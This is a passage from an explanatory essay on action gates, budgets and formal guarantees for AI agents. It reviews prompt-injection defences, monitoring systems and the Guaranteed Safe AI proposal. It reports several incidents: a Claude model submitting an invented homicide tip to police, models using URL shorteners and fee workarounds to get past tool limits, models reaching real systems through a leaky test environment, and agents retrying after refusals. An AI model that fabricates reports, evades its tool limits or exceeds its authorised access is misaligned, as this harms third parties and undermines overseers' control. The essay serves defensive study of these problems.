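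The result about splitting also applies only within one "underwriting boundary", the unit over which the gate adds up exposure. In the coupon test, the boundary was one merchant and one customer over a rolling period. If a fraudster opens ten customer accounts and collects one coupon on each, every account has its own total, every coupon is free, and the shop loses $500. Chen's suggested defences include combining accounts under common control, but that first requires identifying who controls them.

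Another gap involved tools that can carry other commands, such as one that sent raw instructions to a database. A simple version of the gate classed any use of this tool as an external commitment and charged 230. In one case, the instruction deleted a table, which should have been charged 1,000, but the gate let it run because 230 was within the budget of 500. The revised gate reads the instruction before setting the charge, but it detects only the patterns in Chen's tests.

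### What the tests measured

Chen tried the gate in four settings and measured how large a budget it needed before it would run half of what the agents proposed, with riskier classes and larger payments counting for more:

| Setting | Source of the proposals | Budget to run half | Budget to run 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 5 simulated customer-service cases | 289 | 867 |
| Online shop | 30 published runs of GPT-4o | 576 | 1,079 |
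| Airline | 30 published runs of GPT-4o | 1,014 | Not reached |
| Database | 360 runs of three models | 6,457 | Not reached |

The database needed 22 times the budget of the refund desk. Chen attributes the ordering to how hard the worst actions in each setting are to reverse. Much of the gap comes from the assumed losses, because the simulator caps refunds but assigns a loss of about 6,400 to deleting a database table. The figures can help an operator see which actions use up the budget, but they don't show how dangerous databases are in general compared with refunds.

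In the database setting, the gate blocked every table deletion when the budget was 6,250. With a budget of 6,500, agents deleted a table in 53% of runs, and the average loss rose to $947, close to the roughly $1,075 they lost with no gate. The gate cannot distinguish a sensible deletion from a foolish one, so once the budget covers a deletion, the outcome depends on the agent.

The refund simulation offers better evidence that a budget is useful, though it had only five cases. A fixed cap on each action allowed 75% of the agent's activity, with an average loss of $287. A budget of 700 allowed slightly more, 77%, with an average loss of $147. The simulation also counted wrongly refused refunds as losses, so a gate couldn't score well just by blocking everything.

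Chen also ran a live test with GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a real Postgres database. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clean up rows marked as out of date. With no gate, the mistakes cost $1,350 and $700. With a budget of 500, no loss occurred in any of the 30 runs. That was bound to happen if the software worked, because the harmful actions had charges in the thousands. The result confirms that the gate blocks actions whose charges exceed the budget, but it doesn't test whether the charges are right.

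With a budget of 6,500, each GPT model deleted the table in all five runs, while DeepSeek did so in two of five. After a refusal, the models made an average of between 1 and 2.4 further proposals that carried a charge, and the model that made the most on one task made the fewest on the other. Five runs per model are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that a gate has to withstand repeated attempts.

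### Limits learned from past runs

Setting charges requires someone to estimate losses. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for such estimates by comparing each action with records of the agent's earlier work. It mainly targets prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent reads.

Agent-Sentry tracks where each detail of a tool call came from. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and types in the account number, the number comes from a trusted source. If the agent found the number in a file, an attacker may have put it there. Up to three checks follow:

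1. A classifier compares the order of the agent's actions and the sources of their details with past runs. It allows the call, blocks it or marks it as unclear.
2. For unclear calls, the program checks whether sensitive details, such as the recipient, appeared in earlier legitimate runs and come from a trusted source this time.
3. If the call is still unclear, a language model judges whether it fits the user's request.

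The first check can use either a trained statistical model or a set of rules mined from past runs. The results depend heavily on how closely the test runs resemble the recorded ones:

| Test | First check | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New runs similar to the recorded ones | Trained model | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Other benchmarks' tasks, with no runs recorded | Trained model | 90.9% | 64.4% |
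| The same tasks, with other runs recorded | Rules | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| The same tasks, with the test runs themselves recorded | Rules | 94.3% | 95.1% |

The paper's abstract gives the figures in the last row, which are the least informative about new situations because the rules came from the same runs used to test them. The second row, where more than a third of legitimate runs fail, is closer to what a company could expect if its staff start using an agent in a new way.

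The trained version of Agent-Sentry calls the language model for only 3.1% of decisions, and its checks add about 0.07 seconds to an average run. CaMeL, a stricter system that keeps planning separate from untrusted data, blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31% of legitimate runs. Each CaMeL run took 26.6 seconds, compared with 4.3 for Agent-Sentry.

The bound that Sequeira and colleagues place on an agent describes usual behaviour and does not cap losses. The rule-based version allows any action that matches none of its rules, so a completely unfamiliar action can pass. A convincing fake invoice may also get through. The method also relies on the agent's own language model to report where each detail came from, although the program verifies some of these reports.

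### Predicting where a run is heading

Some harmful outcomes come from a series of steps that each look routine. An agent might locate an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link to it. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, trained a small neural network to detect such sequences early. The network keeps a compressed summary of the run so far and predicts how the proposed action would change it. It uses this prediction to compute one score for immediate danger and another for danger that has been building up. The gate allows, holds or blocks the action depending on the scores.

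DreamGuard's network predicts a likely outcome, whereas the models behind shields and reachable sets have to include every possible one. A low score means that the action resembles safe examples from training, but the action could still cause a disaster.

The network takes about 25 milliseconds per call, compared with 5 to 19 seconds for two competing systems that ask a language model to reason about each step. Lin and colleagues trained it on SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which risk builds gradually. On other runs from that collection, it caught 96.3% of the unsafe ones and raised false alarms on 3.7% of the safe ones. Those figures match 26 out of 27 and 1 out of 27, so the test set may have been very small. On three other benchmarks, with the same settings, it caught between 74% and 77% of unsafe runs, with false alarm rates from 9.8% to 29.4%.

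Lin and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds with conformal prediction, which can give a statistical guarantee if future runs resemble the calibration runs. They calibrated on safe runs, so the guarantee would cover false alarms but not missed dangers. The 29.4% rate also shows that a threshold from one setting may mean little in another. In a live trial with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard reached a safety rate of 72.9% and kept 90.4% of the agent's usefulness. That was the best balance among the systems in the trial, but far from a worst-case guarantee.

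### More scrutiny for what can't be undone

Checking everything carefully would be slow and would flood people with requests for approval. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, ask how to divide a limited amount of checking among an agent's actions. Their gate estimates the probability *p* that an action is wrong and the harm *c* if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then chooses the form of scrutiny with the lowest total cost:

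> cost = *γpc* + cost of the check

In this formula, *γ* is the share of errors that remain after the check. Zhang and colleagues assume *γ* is 1 when the action runs directly, 0.42 after automatic verification, 0.15 after a trial run in a sandbox, and 0.04 after human approval. A sandbox is an isolated copy of the system, so this check is available only for actions that the agent can reverse or rehearse.

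Suppose three actions each have a 20% chance of being wrong. With the paper's standard costs, and leaving out a small charge for interrupting people, the gate runs a database search with *c* = 0.05 directly, at a cost of 0.010, because even an automatic check would cost more. It tests a reversible edit with *c* = 0.4 in the sandbox, at a cost of 0.044, compared with 0.080 for running it directly. It sends an irreversible transfer with *c* = 0.9 to a human, at a cost of 0.051, compared with 0.180. A gate based only on the chance of error would treat all three the same way.

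Zhang and colleagues simulated runs of 20 actions each. Apart from the case with no gate, all the rules in the table had the same computing cost:

| Rule for choosing what to check | Runs with a severe error | Actions sent to a human |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 32.8% | 0% |
| Highest chance of error | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Highest chance of error × harm | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with automatic verification only | 15.5% | 0% |
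| CASEL with a budget for the whole run | 11.8% | 4.3% |

Most of the improvement came from matching the check to how reversible the action was. CASEL's own cost formula didn't reduce severe errors more than simply multiplying chance by harm did, but it needed about 30% fewer human approvals.

Adding a budget for the whole run made the results worse. Once an agent had used up its budget, the gate sent even low-risk actions for extra checks, which left less checking for the dangerous ones. The budget also didn't reliably limit harm. It is valid only if each estimate is at least as high as the true expected harm, and in the simulation the estimates were too low for 54% of the actions that ran directly. At the smaller of the two reported budgets, the harm from those actions exceeded the limit by 10%.

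This is consistent with Chen's theorem, which requires charges to be deliberate overestimates. Zhang and colleagues used best estimates, which are often too low. Their result shows what happens to a budget without a safety margin. It also shows that a limit on the total can be a poor guide to where checking helps most.

All these percentages depend on the assumed effectiveness of the checks. When the researchers halved that effectiveness, severe errors under CASEL rose from 7% to 21% of runs. They present the simulation as a comparison of rules, not a forecast for real deployments.

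### Ceilings that need no forecast

For payments, a gate can do without predictions. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose two limits for agents that deal with customers. The agent may carry out an action *a* alone only if its value *v*(*a*) is within a fixed ceiling *κ*, and the values of all such actions over a rolling period may not exceed a second ceiling *K*:

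> *v*(*a*) ≤ *κ* and Σ*v*(*a*) ≤ *K*

Anything above *κ* goes to a human, who can approve it. The second ceiling works like the refund agent's $500 daily cap, so it bounds the worst case as long as the gate adds each refund to the total before paying it. With ceilings of $100 per refund and $1,000 per day, a gate that stopped the agent only after the total passed $1,000 could let it pay out $1,100.

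Aldridge and Krawciw warn against replacing the ceiling with a rule based on how confident the agent is. An agent can be sure that a customer asked for a refund and still be wrong, and the size of the loss doesn't depend on its confidence. They also want people outside the team that builds the agent to help set the ceilings. They recommend watching the combined total when several agents share an underlying model, because an update to the model could cause all the agents to make the same mistake at once.

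Trading agents need more than one kind of limit. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists limits on order value, position size, total exposure, daily loss and number of orders. The daily loss limit does not guarantee a maximum loss. A gate can refuse new orders once the loss reaches the limit, but existing positions can keep losing money, as they did for traders who relied on stop-loss orders.

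In practice, many agents can get around their limits. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined language-model systems for trading options and found 22 that could place orders. Ten had a limit on size or loss that was enforced outside the model. Seven more had a limit that the agent could clear or switch off. The paper recommends that the broker calculate the largest possible loss for each order, and for each option within a spread, before sending the order to the exchange.

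Some actions, such as suspending a customer's account, have no dollar value. For these, Aldridge and Krawciw suggest that each institution define its own severity scale and apply the ceilings to the scores. The gate can then guarantee that the scores stay below a limit, but this doesn't limit the actual harm if the scores understate it, for example if a suspension that scores 3 puts a customer out of business.

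## Where bounds fail because consequences are open-ended

Dollar ceilings work because every payment has an amount that a gate can check. Software agents also take actions with no amount, such as filling in a form on someone else's website. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 used such a form to send Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which the model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages." One page described a killing and asked the public for information. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description. According to the company's report, which the article quotes, Anthropic had barred the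 model from buying anything, logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data or making destructive submissions, but had not forbidden it to submit forms in general.

The tip did no known harm. The police were unaware of it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in the website's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), an Associated Press story. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and other incidents, such as models working around a fee to reach data, and rates the real-world impact of them all as minimal. The company has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

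Suppose a gate had tried to calculate the worst case before the model submitted the form. Detectives might have questioned or even arrested an innocent person who lived on that street. They might have neglected a real lead, or told the victim's family about a new witness. A contract limits the loss on an option spread, and physics limits the stopping distance of a cart, but nothing comparable limits these outcomes.

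A longer list of forbidden actions would have helped only a little. "Never submit a form" would have stopped the tip, but a search box is also a form, so the model could have done very little on most websites. "Never submit anything harmful" would have stopped the tip and allowed searches, but the gate would have had to determine which submissions were harmful.

### Effects missing from the model

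Suppose a company's agent emails next year's prices to an address that looks like a colleague's but is actually a mailing list with 4,000 customers on it. The gate models sending an email as adding one message to one inbox. Its calculation is correct for that model, but the model leaves out delivery to everyone on the list.

The cart on the oily floor had a milder version of this problem because its model included braking. The designers had assumed too narrow a range for it, and a wider range would have restored the guarantee. If a model leaves out mailing lists entirely, widening its existing ranges won't add them.

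Even reading a web page can have effects that a model of the action's consequences omits. Some of the Claude models in Anthropic's report used URL-shortening services to get around limits in their page-fetching tool. Creating a short link adds an entry to someone else's database. The operator of one such service, da.gd, contacted Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). A gate that treated every page request as harmless reading would have allowed these requests.

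### A horizon with no end

When an agent publishes code for other programmers to reuse, any flaw in it can spread to their programs, and then to programs that depend on those. A serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used component for recording what a program does, went unnoticed from 2013 to 2021.

The calculation for the cart could end after 2.5 seconds because a stopped cart stays safe. Published code has no comparable state in which it is sure to cause no further harm. If the gate stops counting losses after a year, it treats every later loss as zero.

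The gate could instead discount later losses, as economists do, so that an endless series of them adds up to a finite total. For a worst case of $1 million a year forever, the total is $1 million divided by the yearly discount rate, or $20 million at 5% and $100 million at 1%. A gate with a $50 million limit would allow the code at 5% and refuse the same code at 1%. Discounting also needs a ceiling on each year's loss, and nobody knows that ceiling for code that anyone may use for anything.

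### People who respond

An agent might email a supplier to ask for an extra month to pay a bill. The supplier takes this as a sign that the company is short of money and demands cash on delivery. Other suppliers hear about it and do the same, and soon the company really is short of money. The email was truthful, and all the damage came from how people reacted to it.

Gates for self-driving cars also have to allow for what other people do, but another driver can travel only a limited distance in three seconds, and traffic law narrows the possibilities further. A supplier who receives an agent's email has weeks to respond and can do almost anything.

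People also change their behaviour as they get used to a machine, so past results can become misleading. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without needing its test driver. That record may stop being a good guide if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars. Other people will look for gaps on purpose. Fraudsters who learn that a shop's agent can issue coupons of up to $50 without approval will ask for $50 coupons.

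### Harm without a common measure

A hospital's agent is deciding whether to send a patient a reminder letter. The letter might reveal the diagnosis to the patient's family, but without the letter the patient might miss a treatment. The gate's test compares a single loss *L* with a single limit *B*, so someone would have to decide how many missed treatments are as bad as one revealed diagnosis.

Designers can avoid some of the weighing of one harm against another by setting separate limits, such as no payment above $500 and no diagnosis in a letter. The agent may then take only actions that meet every limit. This works for harms that somebody can count or detect. But the distress of a murder victim's family has no natural unit, and a limit of zero would forbid the police from ever contacting them.

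People may not even agree whether harm has occurred. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague concept with controversial borderline cases. The patient in the example might be relieved that the family finally knows.

### Actions that nobody can undo

If an agent publishes a file by mistake, it can delete its own copy, but not the copies that other people have downloaded. The company can still limit the damage from a leaked password by cancelling it, but has no similar way to limit the damage from leaked medical records.

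The gate's test requires a fallback that can keep the loss within the limit after the action. Cancelling the password is one such fallback, and so is the 48-hour window Railway now gives customers to undo a deletion. The medical records have no such fallback, so allowing the action would mean accepting whatever loss follows.

An irreversible action can still have a bound. If the refund agent cannot get a $50 refund back, the loss stays at $50. The bound fails when an action is irreversible and its effects can keep growing.

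A fallback is also useless until somebody notices that it's needed. If Anthropic had told the police the next day that the tip was false, that would probably have prevented most of the harm. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

### Too wide or too narrow

A designer could try to cover missing effects and unpredictable people by adding them to the disturbance set. Suppose a shop's agent wants to send a customer the email "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday", and the gate has a limit of $1,000. With invented figures, the result depends on the set as follows:

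| What the calculation allows to happen | Worst case | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The customer reads the email or ignores it | The customer cancels a $60 order | Allow |
| The email may also reach the wrong person | A $5,000 claim over a leaked address | Refuse |
| Anything that nobody can rule out | A death | Refuse this email and every other |

The last row is far-fetched, but a customer who stays at home for the parcel might fall down the stairs. Any email could lead to similar harm, so the gate blocks them all.

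Refusing doesn't help, because a customer who gets no email might go out and be hit by a bus. If *M* is the loss in the worst outcome that the set contains, then for every action *a*, including doing nothing:

> max over *w* in *W* of *L*(*s*, *a*, *F*, *w*) = *M*

All the options now have the same worst case, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer any of them. When the gate blocked a step, the cart could brake and reach a safe state, but no state is safe with a disturbance set this wide.

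Measuring each loss relative to doing nothing, as Chen's gate does with its substitutes, gives the same result. In some possible course of events, someone dies if the agent sends the email and no one is harmed if it doesn't, so the largest possible difference is still a death.

A narrower set of possibilities gives a useful bound, but the bound is wrong if something outside the set happens. The designer of LaValle's sonar, which sometimes misses its echo, faces the same choice. But an engineer can at least test a sonar and list the ways it fails, while nobody can list everything the readers of an email might do.

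For option spreads and cars, someone with authority has already set limits. The contract fixes what the trader owes, and traffic law defines what other drivers may do. A company can sometimes set its own limit by contract. If its terms cap its liability at $500 per customer and the courts uphold them, its legal loss from a mistaken email to one customer is at most $500. The cap doesn't limit the customer's loss, so a gate that used it as the worst case would protect the company but leave the customer exposed.

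One can also reasonably leave out the fall down the stairs because it is so unlikely, but the result then depends on probabilities and is no longer a worst-case bound.

### What no program can decide

Even a perfect model of the world would leave a mathematical obstacle. In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in the paper "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" that no program can determine, for every other program, whether running it would harm people. Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can take any program and input and always determine correctly whether that program will eventually stop. The argument goes as follows:

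1. Suppose that a checker called Harm always gave the right answer.
2. Take any program *T*. Write an agent that first runs *T* in isolation, where it can do no damage, and deletes a hospital's records if *T* ever stops.
3. This agent does harm if *T* stops, and otherwise does none.
4. Harm's answer about the agent would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. No program can do this for every *T*, so Harm cannot exist.

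For example, *T* could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To decide whether the agent is safe, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a gate can still be right about particular ones, as the refund agent's gate is. The theorem also depends on an unlimited horizon. If the safety rule covers only the agent's next million steps, the checker can simulate them all. Nor does the theorem strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite and a checker could in principle go through every state. But a computer with 16 GB of memory has about 2 to the power of 128 billion states, which is far too many to check in practice.

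A related argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given piece of data. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any fixed proof system can establish high complexity only up to some limit. Suppose a hospital's agent may encrypt files only with a key that no program shorter than a million bits can print. Almost every random two-million-bit key meets this rule, because fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs are shorter than a million bits, and they can print only a tiny fraction of the 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible keys.

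Suppose a gate whose code is much shorter than a million bits could prove that a particular key meets the rule. A short program could then search through all the gate's possible proofs and print the first key proved acceptable. Since this program is also shorter than a million bits, the key breaks the rule and the proof was wrong. A gate that never produces a false proof must therefore refuse every key, although nearly all of them meet the rule.

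### Refusing whatever the gate can't prove safe

The usual reply to these theorems is that a gate doesn't have to decide every case. It can refuse any action it can't prove safe. It will refuse some safe actions, but it will never allow an unsafe one as long as its proofs and model are correct. Gates based on over-approximated reachable sets already work this way. The agent with the Goldbach search would stay switched off, and nothing useful would be lost.

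How many useful actions this policy refuses depends on the form of the actions. The refund gate only has to add two numbers, so it never refuses a refund that would fit under the cap. If an agent proposes long programs, a cautious gate may refuse most of the useful ones. Designers can reduce these refusals by having the agent prove its programs safe, which is harder than checking a proof. In proof-carrying code, a method George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and the receiver only checks the proof. The gate can then stay small and fast while the agent looks for programs it can prove safe.

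The policy also assumes that blocking an action is safe. That holds for a refund, but people may drown if the gate blocks an agent's flood warning because it can't rule out a panic.

This reply answers the undecidability theorems well, and they are a smaller obstacle than they first appear. To judge the Philadelphia tip, a gate would have needed information about what police do with tips and whether this one was true, not a solution to the halting problem.

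### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, made the main proposal for extending guarantees to the wider world. They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, for instance, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers also compare AI with bridge building. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

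A "guaranteed safe" AI system has three components besides the AI itself:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof that nothing goes wrong, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects. It cannot cover every such effect of the email to the mailing list.

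Moon and Varshney's proofs about agentic frameworks cover only what the agent sends out through its interface. With a world model, a verifier could also cover what happens next. For example, it could address whether a refund reaches a fraudster as well as whether it fits under the cap.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
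|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions remain implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
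| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 offers the most safety, but only for rules that don't depend on the surroundings. The refund cap comes close, because the gate keeps the total at or below $500 whatever the customers do. For aircraft and similar machines, engineers can write world models by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this may be impossible for an AI that deals directly with human users or the world economy. In those cases a machine would have to learn the model, or a language model could write it as a program that people can read and audit. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

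They also rank specifications, from human judges' intuitions, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete statement of everything people might want in every context. Their example of a hard case is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful avoids this need, but it requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

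A limited, hand-written rule would have been enough to stop the agent in Philadelphia from sending the tip by itself. The rule could require a person's approval before the agent submitted anything to a government website, which takes no model of police work. "Never mislead the police" is closer to what Anthropic would have wanted, but to enforce it, a gate would have to determine whether each statement was true.

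Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check the specification against all of them. This is a disturbance set, so it leads to the same choice between a set so broad that the verifier must treat every email as potentially fatal and a narrower one that may leave out what people actually do.

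### Dickson's objections

Later in 2024, Andrew Dickson criticised such proposals in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety", an essay on the forum LessWrong. One of his objections is that a proof establishes facts about symbols, not about the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues had already conceded this. They define every guarantee relative to a world model and want people to be able to audit the model or monitor it during operation. ModelPlex does such monitoring for a water tank by comparing each measured level with the predicted one, but for an agent that sends emails, it is unclear what to measure. Dickson's objection therefore limits what "guaranteed" can mean, but the proofs behind aircraft controllers have the same limitation and are still useful.

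Dickson also doubted that AI would speed up this kind of verification soon enough to matter. Dalrymple and colleagues expected machine learning to make proofs much easier to produce, and later work supports this. For example, language models wrote all the proofs for Moon and Varshney's agents. Dickson's objection still has some force for the other two components, the specification and the world model. Dafny accepted an empty specification for one of those agents, and no program can certify that a model of a police department is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves name predictive accuracy as a main challenge for AI-written world models.

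Dickson also objects that even with perfect laws of physics, a prediction needs measurements of the present state, and nobody can measure a human body or a city completely. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't supply. They propose to infer those facts from data and to allow cautiously for what remains unknown. This is sensible, but the guarantee is then only as good as the data, so the objection still applies to any claim of certainty about effects on people.

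Designers can sometimes get around the missing measurements by choosing a rule that is easier to prove. For example, an engineer would need a model of the human body to prove that the products of a DNA synthesis machine can't hurt anyone. The engineer could instead prove that the machine makes only sequences on an approved list, which requires just a model of the machine. Experts still have to decide what goes on the list, and the proof doesn't show that they chose correctly.

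Dickson's most serious objection is that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the more general objection that the world is too complex.

They first point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that a verifier proves an agent safe for *n* steps and that the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step. The agent then stays safe in reality with a probability of at least:

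> (1 − *ε*)ⁿ

With *ε* at 0.1%, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 90% over 100 steps, 37% over 1,000 and 0.005% over 10,000. The agent may be much safer than that, but the guarantee becomes worthless for long runs unless *ε* is tiny, and it falls to zero over an unlimited horizon. Someone also has to justify the value of *ε*. Engineers can measure how often a model of a car's brakes fails, but they have no comparable record for a model of how everyone who might read an email will react.

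Their second answer is that an AI has to predict the world well to carry out a complicated plan against humanity, so if such an AI can exist, a sufficiently accurate world model can too. But the AI needs to predict only one course of events that works, while a verifier has to cover every course of events that might cause harm. The AI's knowledge might also be in a neural network that nobody can interpret, so it wouldn't give the verifier a model that people can audit.

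Finally, they reply that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over testing because other people can examine a written assumption and find the mistake. But the assumption can still be false, so Dickson's objection about complexity still applies to open-ended actions. The objection is much weaker when a rule covers only what passes through a narrow interface, such as a refund tool with a daily cap.

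The argument about powerful planners also applies only to harm that an AI plans. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model doing made-up tasks on random pages, and the published accounts contain no sign that it was trying to mislead the police. An agent can cause this kind of harm without being able to predict it, so the agent's abilities are not evidence that anyone could build a model that predicts it.

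## Weaker guarantees for open-ended actions

An operator who can't calculate the worst case of sending an email or submitting a web form still has weaker options. They can restrict what the action touches, limit the probability or average size of a large loss, discourage changes that are hard to reverse, or arrange for someone to pay for the damage. Each option relies on a different assumption, so using more than one often makes sense.

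### Restricting what an action can touch

The most dependable option is to replace the open-ended action with one whose worst case is bounded. The agent can save a draft instead of sending an email, edit an isolated copy instead of the live database, or pay with a prepaid card that holds $200. Because customers don't receive the draft, nobody has to predict how they will react to it.

The guarantee is that nothing outside the boundary changes until someone moves the result across it, so that person now has to make the open-ended decision. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would have remained a draft until someone reviewed it. An attentive reviewer would have noticed that the description had no source, but one who approves 300 drafts a day might have missed it.

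The boundary also has to be closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a third-party test environment was misconfigured and connected to the internet. The models had been told it was offline. Anthropic had relied largely on the environment's isolation for protection. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and monitor each run as it happens.

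For payments, the authorisation itself can set limits on what an agent may buy. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol does this. A user who is present approves a specific shopping cart, while a user who is away signs an "intent mandate" that lets the agent buy things within stated conditions. If those conditions include a spending cap, the cap is a worst-case bound on the money spent, but not on the consequences of the purchases. An agent with $200 could spend it on bulk text messages to strangers.

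*Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies "trap reads", in which looking at something makes a change the agent needs permanently unavailable. An everyday example is a download link that expires after one visit. Designers often treat read-only access as harmless, and recent tests of agents' side effects count trap reads at most as wasted calls.

### The average of the worst cases

If an action has to reach the outside world, the operator can try to limit the average severity of its worst outcomes. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at the 95% level is the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes.

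Suppose an action has 100 equally likely outcomes. It costs nothing in 90 of them, $100 in five, $1,000 in four and $20,000 in one. The average loss is $245. The worst 5% of outcomes are the last five, so:

> CVaR₉₅ = (4 × $1,000 + $20,000) / 5 = $4,800

A simpler measure, value at risk, is the loss that 95% of outcomes don't exceed, which is $100 here. If the $20,000 loss grew to $200,000, value at risk would still be $100, but CVaR would rise to $40,800.

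A loss can exceed the CVaR limit. A gate with a $5,000 limit would allow this action, even though the operator would lose $20,000 one time in a hundred. The CVaR estimate is also only as accurate as the estimated probabilities of rare outcomes, for which there is the least data.

In November 2026, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, applied a related measure to language-model agents that work in several steps. All the steps share one budget, which starts at 20 points:

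1. The agent proposes an action, and the program generates 200 possible outputs for it.
2. The program gives each output a cost, using rules about the tool and its arguments together with a language model's judgement.
3. It averages roughly the costliest 5% of the outputs, with extra weight on the highest costs.
4. If this tail score fits in the remaining budget, the step runs and its cost comes out of the budget. Otherwise the program blocks the action and asks for another. After a few failed attempts, it ends the task with a fixed safe response.

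Under the rules alone, an irreversible action in the "critical" class would use at least 26.4 points, more than the whole budget. The language model then adjusts that figure using its judgement.

Across four models, the budget reduced the success rate of direct attacks, which appear in the user's own request, from 76.9% to 45.2%. For attacks hidden in material the agent reads, the rate fell from 48.6% to 29.7%. Performance without an attack hardly changed. Replacing the tail measure with an ordinary average raised the success rate of direct attacks on GPT-5.2 from 48.4% to 77.8%. The method used 2.3 times as much computation as an undefended agent. On another benchmark, with GPT-4o, it missed 3.9% of risky cases but flagged 36.7% of harmless ones.

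These reductions are useful, but they don't amount to a guarantee if an attacker still succeeds 45% of the time. The budget is measured in points, so it limits real losses only if the points track them. The 200 samples capture variation in the agent's output but contain little information about how other people would respond to it. They can also miss rare disasters. If one output in 1,000 is catastrophic, there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 samples will be.

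### Maximum possible and maximum probable loss

Insurers also had to choose between planning for worst cases and planning for likely ones. For a $10 million warehouse, the maximum possible loss is $10 million, because the whole building could burn down. If sprinklers and fire doors would normally confine a fire to one section, the maximum *probable* loss might be $2 million. According to O'Reilly's *The Risk of Trading*, insurers relied on worst-case figures well into the 1960s. As their analysis and computers improved, they moved towards using the most likely losses.

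An open-ended action has no useful maximum possible loss, so an insurer can offer only a probable maximum loss. Fire insurers can estimate this figure from long records of fires in similar buildings. Agents have short records, and a new model or tool can make even those out of date. The estimate also assumes that the safeguards work, and a fire can still cause a $10 million loss if the sprinklers fail.

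### Bounding the probability of harm

CVaR and probable loss both start from a single estimate of the probabilities. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what a gate can guarantee when several theories of the world fit the data and nobody knows which is right.

Take the agent that wants to ask a supplier for an extra month to pay a bill. The harm is that suppliers conclude the company is in trouble and demand cash. Suppose four theories of how suppliers behave started out equally likely, and the evidence so far has changed their probabilities to these:

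| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 9% | 20% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is about 3%, so a gate with a 5% limit would allow the email. But if theory C is true, the chance of harm is 20%.

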